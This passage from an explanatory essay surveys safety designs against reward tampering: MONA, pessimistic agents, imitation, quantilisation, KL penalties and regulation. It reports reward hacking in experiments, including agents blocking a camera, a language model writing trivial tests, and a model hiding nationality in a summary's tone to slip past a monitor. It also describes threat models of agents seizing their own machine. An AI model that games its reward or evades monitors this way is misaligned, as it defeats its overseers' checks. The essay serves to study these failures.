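Farquhar and colleagues computed the best behaviour for horizons from one step to the full 50, and agents with longer horizons blocked the camera more often. The agent with a one-step horizon and accurate approval pushed in one box and stopped. When the researchers trained neural networks instead, ordinary training again led to blocking, but MONA did not. MONA also stopped the blocking in a network that had started out blocking the camera every time, so it does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick.

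Random errors in the approval scores made the one-step agent less reliable at the task, so the agent needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance with no blocking. In a version with four translucent boxes, blocking the view could take up to three of them, and longer horizons were safe when blocking was harder. Designers of a real system wouldn't know how hard blocking was, so they would have to guess cautiously.

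The camera in this world is closer to Cohen's clock than to the camera in the displayed-number scenario, because it controls when the episode ends and the agent blocks it to keep collecting reward. The agent also doesn't have to work out where its reward comes from, since the planning method is given the rules of the grid. The experiment is good evidence about horizons, but it doesn't test what an agent would do about the distal and proximal models.

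The approval scores in the grid were also unusually good. The researchers calculated them from a policy that already did the task as intended, which nobody could do for a task like improving the world. Their experiments with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, used much cruder scores. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The scores for the tests measured only whether they were correct. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Under MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on hidden, high-quality tests.

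In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from its own summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. With ordinary training, the model scored higher by learning to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. With MONA, it scored roughly 0.4 and its decisions did not depend on nationality.

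The hidden signal came back when the researchers based approval on results. They had a frozen copy of a model finish the task and used its score as approval for the summary, and the trained model learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy without the monitor detecting it. Approval based on the displayed number would have the same problem. If the supervisor waited to see what number arrived before approving an action, covering the camera would look excellent. Covering the camera would also look good if the supervisor asked a prediction market what number the machine would store, because well-informed traders would bet on the number on the sheet of paper. The supervisor has to judge instead whether the plan seems good for the world.

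MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, and putting up a sheet of paper may take only one. In the running example, the sheet brings 0.4 more immediate reward than honest work, so the agent will prefer honest work only if the supervisor's approval of it exceeds approval of the sheet by more than 0.4. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that the agent has an incentive to influence its current approval score, for instance by misleading the supervisor, but not its later scores.

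"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" predicts that MONA will earn less reward than ordinary training, almost by definition. AlphaGo's Move 37, for example, baffled expert players, who would hardly have approved it in advance. But if the approval scores come from an expert's expected results, a perfectly optimised MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, so the method can improve on imitation. The paper doesn't recommend MONA for current systems, on the view that developers can still monitor and patch them.

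### Planning for the worst

Cohen's pessimistic agent may look a long way ahead. It breaks the second assumption, because it doesn't weigh the value of information as a rational planner would. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that lists its world models from most to least probable and keeps the top ones until together they hold more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. It then chooses the policy whose worst result among those models is best:

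$$\pi_t = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^{\beta}} V_\nu^{\pi}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_t^{\beta}$ is the set of models that it keeps, and $V_\nu^{\pi}$ is the discounted reward that model $\nu$ predicts for policy $\pi$.

Suppose the agent is choosing between honest work and covering the camera for good, and takes three models seriously.

| Model | Probability | Reward per step from honest work | Reward per step from covering the camera |
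|---|---|---|---|
| Reward equals the number on the box | 90% | 0.6 | 0.5, as the world declines |
| Reward equals the number the camera sees | 8% | 0.6 | 1 |
| Reward stops forever if the agent covers the camera | 2% | 0.6 | 0 |

With $\beta$ at 0.95, the agent keeps the first two models. The worst result of covering the camera is 0.5, so the agent works honestly. It doesn't test the sheet of paper either. Testing it would help only if the second model were true, and the agent judges the plan by the first, under which the test wastes a step.

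Suppose glare on the display refutes the first model. The other two keep their odds of 4 to 1, so the second has a probability of 80 per cent and the third 20 per cent. At $\beta = 0.95$ the agent keeps both, and the third model still stops it from covering the camera. At $\beta = 0.75$ it keeps only the second and covers the camera immediately, even though it would have worked honestly before the glare. A mildly pessimistic agent can thus behave well for years and then start tampering after a chance event such as glare.

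The third model makes exactly the same predictions as the second until the agent covers the camera, so no amount of ordinary experience can rule it out. The proximal model could not be ruled out for the same reason. This ambiguity, which causes the trouble in the displayed-number scenario, keeps the agent cautious here.

Cohen and Hutter turn this into a theorem. Take any event that has never happened, within limits on how hard it is to compute whether it has happened. If the designers set $\beta$ high enough, the agent will very probably never be the one to cause it for the first time. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. The probability of failure is at most

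$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial belief in the true model of the world, and $c_E$ compares the plausibility of "the same world, but reward stops after this event" with that of the true model.

The bound can require extreme pessimism. Suppose describing the event takes 20 extra bits, so that $c_E$ is about one in a million, and the agent initially gives the true model a probability of 10 per cent. To keep the probability of failure to 1 per cent, $1-\beta$ can be no more than about one in a billion. The agent then has to take seriously an enormous number of far-fetched models, and almost anything new would be disastrous according to at least one of them.

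An agent this cautious would never learn much by itself, so it has a mentor, who may be a person. It asks the mentor to act when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's own plan would in the worst case, or when every plan it considers has a worst case of zero. As it watches the mentor act without disaster, it drops the models that predicted disaster. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking falls towards zero.

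The agent can also do better than its mentor. In the paper's example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns a half. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, since both choices have precedents and heads is clearly better.

These guarantees hold only if the true world is among the agent's models, and they don't limit how long the agent may take to catch up with the mentor. The safety theorem also covers only events that have never happened before. If the mentor once tapes over the lens to clean the display, the theorem no longer rules out covering the lens, though it still applies to covering it with a false number. The agent as defined also needs far too much computation to run except with very simple models.

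Cohen was stuck trying to build a practical version when he spoke to Hear This Idea. He was more hopeful about RAMBO, a design by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes that trains two neural networks against each other. One learns a policy that gets high reward, and the other learns a model of the world that fits past data but gives that policy a low reward. Cohen thinks a much larger version could plausibly be both safe and superhuman.

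### Copying people

He would prefer that nobody use any of his designs and that everyone stick to imitation learning, in which a system learns to predict what a person would do and then does it. The argument about the camera doesn't apply to such a system, because the system doesn't choose its actions to raise a number.

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system trained to imitate people probably wouldn't cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, and a system that took over the world and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person.

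Several writers have replied that something inside the imitator might have other goals. One such argument, which Cohen and Hutter trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that very good prediction requires some part of the system to decide what to think about. That part would have the goal of predicting accurately, and it could do so better if it controlled the world's resources.

Their answer resembles Cohen's point about chess. The part that directs attention could believe that its choices affect only the computation it belongs to, or that they affect a computer on Earth and, through it, everything else. Both beliefs fit its experience, since its choices have never visibly affected anything outside the computation before that computation was finished. The first belief is much simpler, so the part should never give the second much weight. Although it must know a lot about Earth to predict people,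 the second belief is still more complex because it also requires a model of what would happen on Earth if the part made choices it has never made.

That is a reasonable defence of a system that only predicts. It depends on the system having an inductive bias towards simple models of its own influence, which nobody has measured in a real network. It also no longer applies if developers train the imitator further for reward, as they did with ChatGPT.

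A system that perfectly copies a person is limited by that person's abilities. If engineers have spent years failing to fix a city's water supply, a system that copies them will fail in the same way, though it may work faster and cost less.

### Copying people's best work

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, lies between imitation and maximisation. A quantiliser imitates a person but keeps only the behaviour that scores above some percentile of what the person would usually do. If it keeps the top fraction $q$, and the imitation model gives an action probability $p$, the quantiliser takes that action with probability at most $p/q$. A quantiliser that keeps the top tenth therefore makes a rare mistake at most ten times as often as the imitation model would.

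An exact model of a person could be restricted to as little as the top trillionth of human behaviour. Cohen thinks the resulting system would probably be very useful and still unlikely to take over the world, because it would never do anything a person would never do.

In practice, nobody has an exact model of what people do. Every real situation is slightly new, so a sensible imitator is never sure what a person would do. In Cohen's example, the imitator can't rule out various strange actions, so it gives each a probability of one in a million. The table applies this to covering the camera, assuming that covering it scores higher than any other action. In the middle column, the model is exact and people would cover the camera once in a thousand trillion times.

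| Share of behaviour that the system keeps | Chance of covering the camera with an exact model | Chance when the model gives it one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Top thousandth | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Top millionth | 1 in a billion | certain |
| Top trillionth | 1 in 1,000 | certain |

When the selection is more extreme than the model's uncertainty, the system picks from actions that the model simply has not ruled out. Cohen says the system is then really just optimising. Selecting from the top tenth looks safe enough, although a system that did this afresh at every step would still cover its camera about once in 100,000 steps.

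Developers already use something similar. They train a language model to predict human text, then train it for reward with a penalty for straying from the predictive model. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the system always takes an action to which the predictive model assigned probability $p$, the penalty is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, or about 20 bits for one in a million. If each bit subtracts 0.01 from the reward, covering the camera at those odds loses 0.2 once and gains 0.4 on every later step. The predictive model's training data also has no examples of a person continuing from there, so the model may assign similar probabilities to many continuations, and further departures may add little to the penalty.

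In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that if the predictive model is a Bayesian imitation of someone trustworthy, the KL penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent. They also trained a language model to maximize reward and found some evidence that the result matters in practice, though they consider current systems too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. Farquhar and colleagues similarly object that the distance from a starting policy has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is.

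The 2024 paper proposes replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Cohen had earlier described the idea on Hear This Idea as an imitator whose probabilities don't add up to one. If it predicts a person's behaviour with 99.99 per cent confidence, it uses the remaining 0.01 per cent to request another demonstration instead of spreading it over strange actions. Strange actions then have zero probability, so no amount of selection can produce them.

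At one action a second, such an imitator would ask for help about nine times a day, which seems manageable. It would ask far more often in unfamiliar situations, where people would most like it to act alone. The design also requires the imitator to detect its own uncertainty, which is hard to check in a neural network.

### Inferring what people want

Cohen argues that the same ambiguity arises in inverse reinforcement learning. The agent infers its goal from people's behaviour instead of receiving a reward, but it still has to observe that behaviour somehow.

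Suppose the agent has thousands of recordings of people repairing pumps. On the distal model, the people acted to bring about good things such as clean water. On the proximal model, they acted so that human-like actions would be entered into the machine housing the agent. Every recorded repair had both effects. An agent that adopted the proximal model would take over the machine and keep human-like actions being entered into it, whether or not anyone had clean water.

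This agent would forge the recordings, even though they are its evidence, because it thinks that people wanted recordings.

Cohen grants that an agent might find the proximal model less plausible here than in the case of reward, which would break the third assumption. There is good reason for this, because if people only wanted the machine to record something human-like, any human activity would have done, even drumming their fingers. Suppose there are 100 equally human-like ways to spend an hour, so the proximal model gives repairing a pump a probability of 1 in 100, while the distal model gives it one half. Each hour of repairs then favours the distal model by 50 to 1. The proximal model can avoid this penalty only if it is made more specific, so that people wanted the machine to record pump repairs in particular. That version fits perfectly, but recording pump repairs is a strange thing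 to want, especially for people who didn't know about the machine.

The designers would have an advantage if they recorded people who didn't know they were being recorded and the agent knew they were unaware, although secret recording has obvious problems. The advantage depends on the agent having a sound view of what people are likely to want. The agent would also have to distinguish people's goals from their mistakes, a difficulty that Cohen's perfect box removes.

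### Restricting long-term planners

Each of these designs limits the agent in some way, so a developer who wants the most capable agent will be tempted to skip them. Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues therefore propose in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They don't think safety tests would be enough, because testing such an agent is unlikely to reveal its dangerous tendencies.

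It is hard to tell which systems plan over the long term. An inspector could read the planning horizon of an agent like AIXI from its program, but no line of code in a trained network specifies how far ahead it plans. Farquhar and colleagues point out that short-sighted training can produce behaviour that works over longer periods, just as models trained to predict the next word write coherent paragraphs. Inspectors could examine the training process instead, checking how far back it credits each reward to earlier actions. This would catch the clearest cases, but it would also catch many harmless systems and miss any network that had learned to plan ahead on its own.

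Turner's account of training suggests another objection. If reinforcement learning rarely produces agents that seek reward, the law would deprive people of useful systems to prevent something unlikely. The article also argues that long-term planners in general have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, so its case doesn't depend entirely on reward. But that broader claim needs its own support, and Thorstad's criticism of power-seeking arguments applies to it.

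Timing a ban is also hard. Banning only agents far more capable than today's would sacrifice little now, but someone has to set the threshold before anyone has built an agent that crosses it. Governments can't wait for a clear warning if Cohen is right that a capable agent would behave well until it could win. But if he is wrong, they may set the threshold too low and lose long-term planning in medicine or engineering, where it could do the most good.

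Controls on resources would be easier to enforce than rules about planning horizons, since a large data centre is hard to hide. But they are also less precise, because a big imitation learner, which Cohen considers safe, may need as much computing power as the agents he wants to ban. A developer who already has a capable imitator could also start training it for long-term reward with much less computing power than it took to build.
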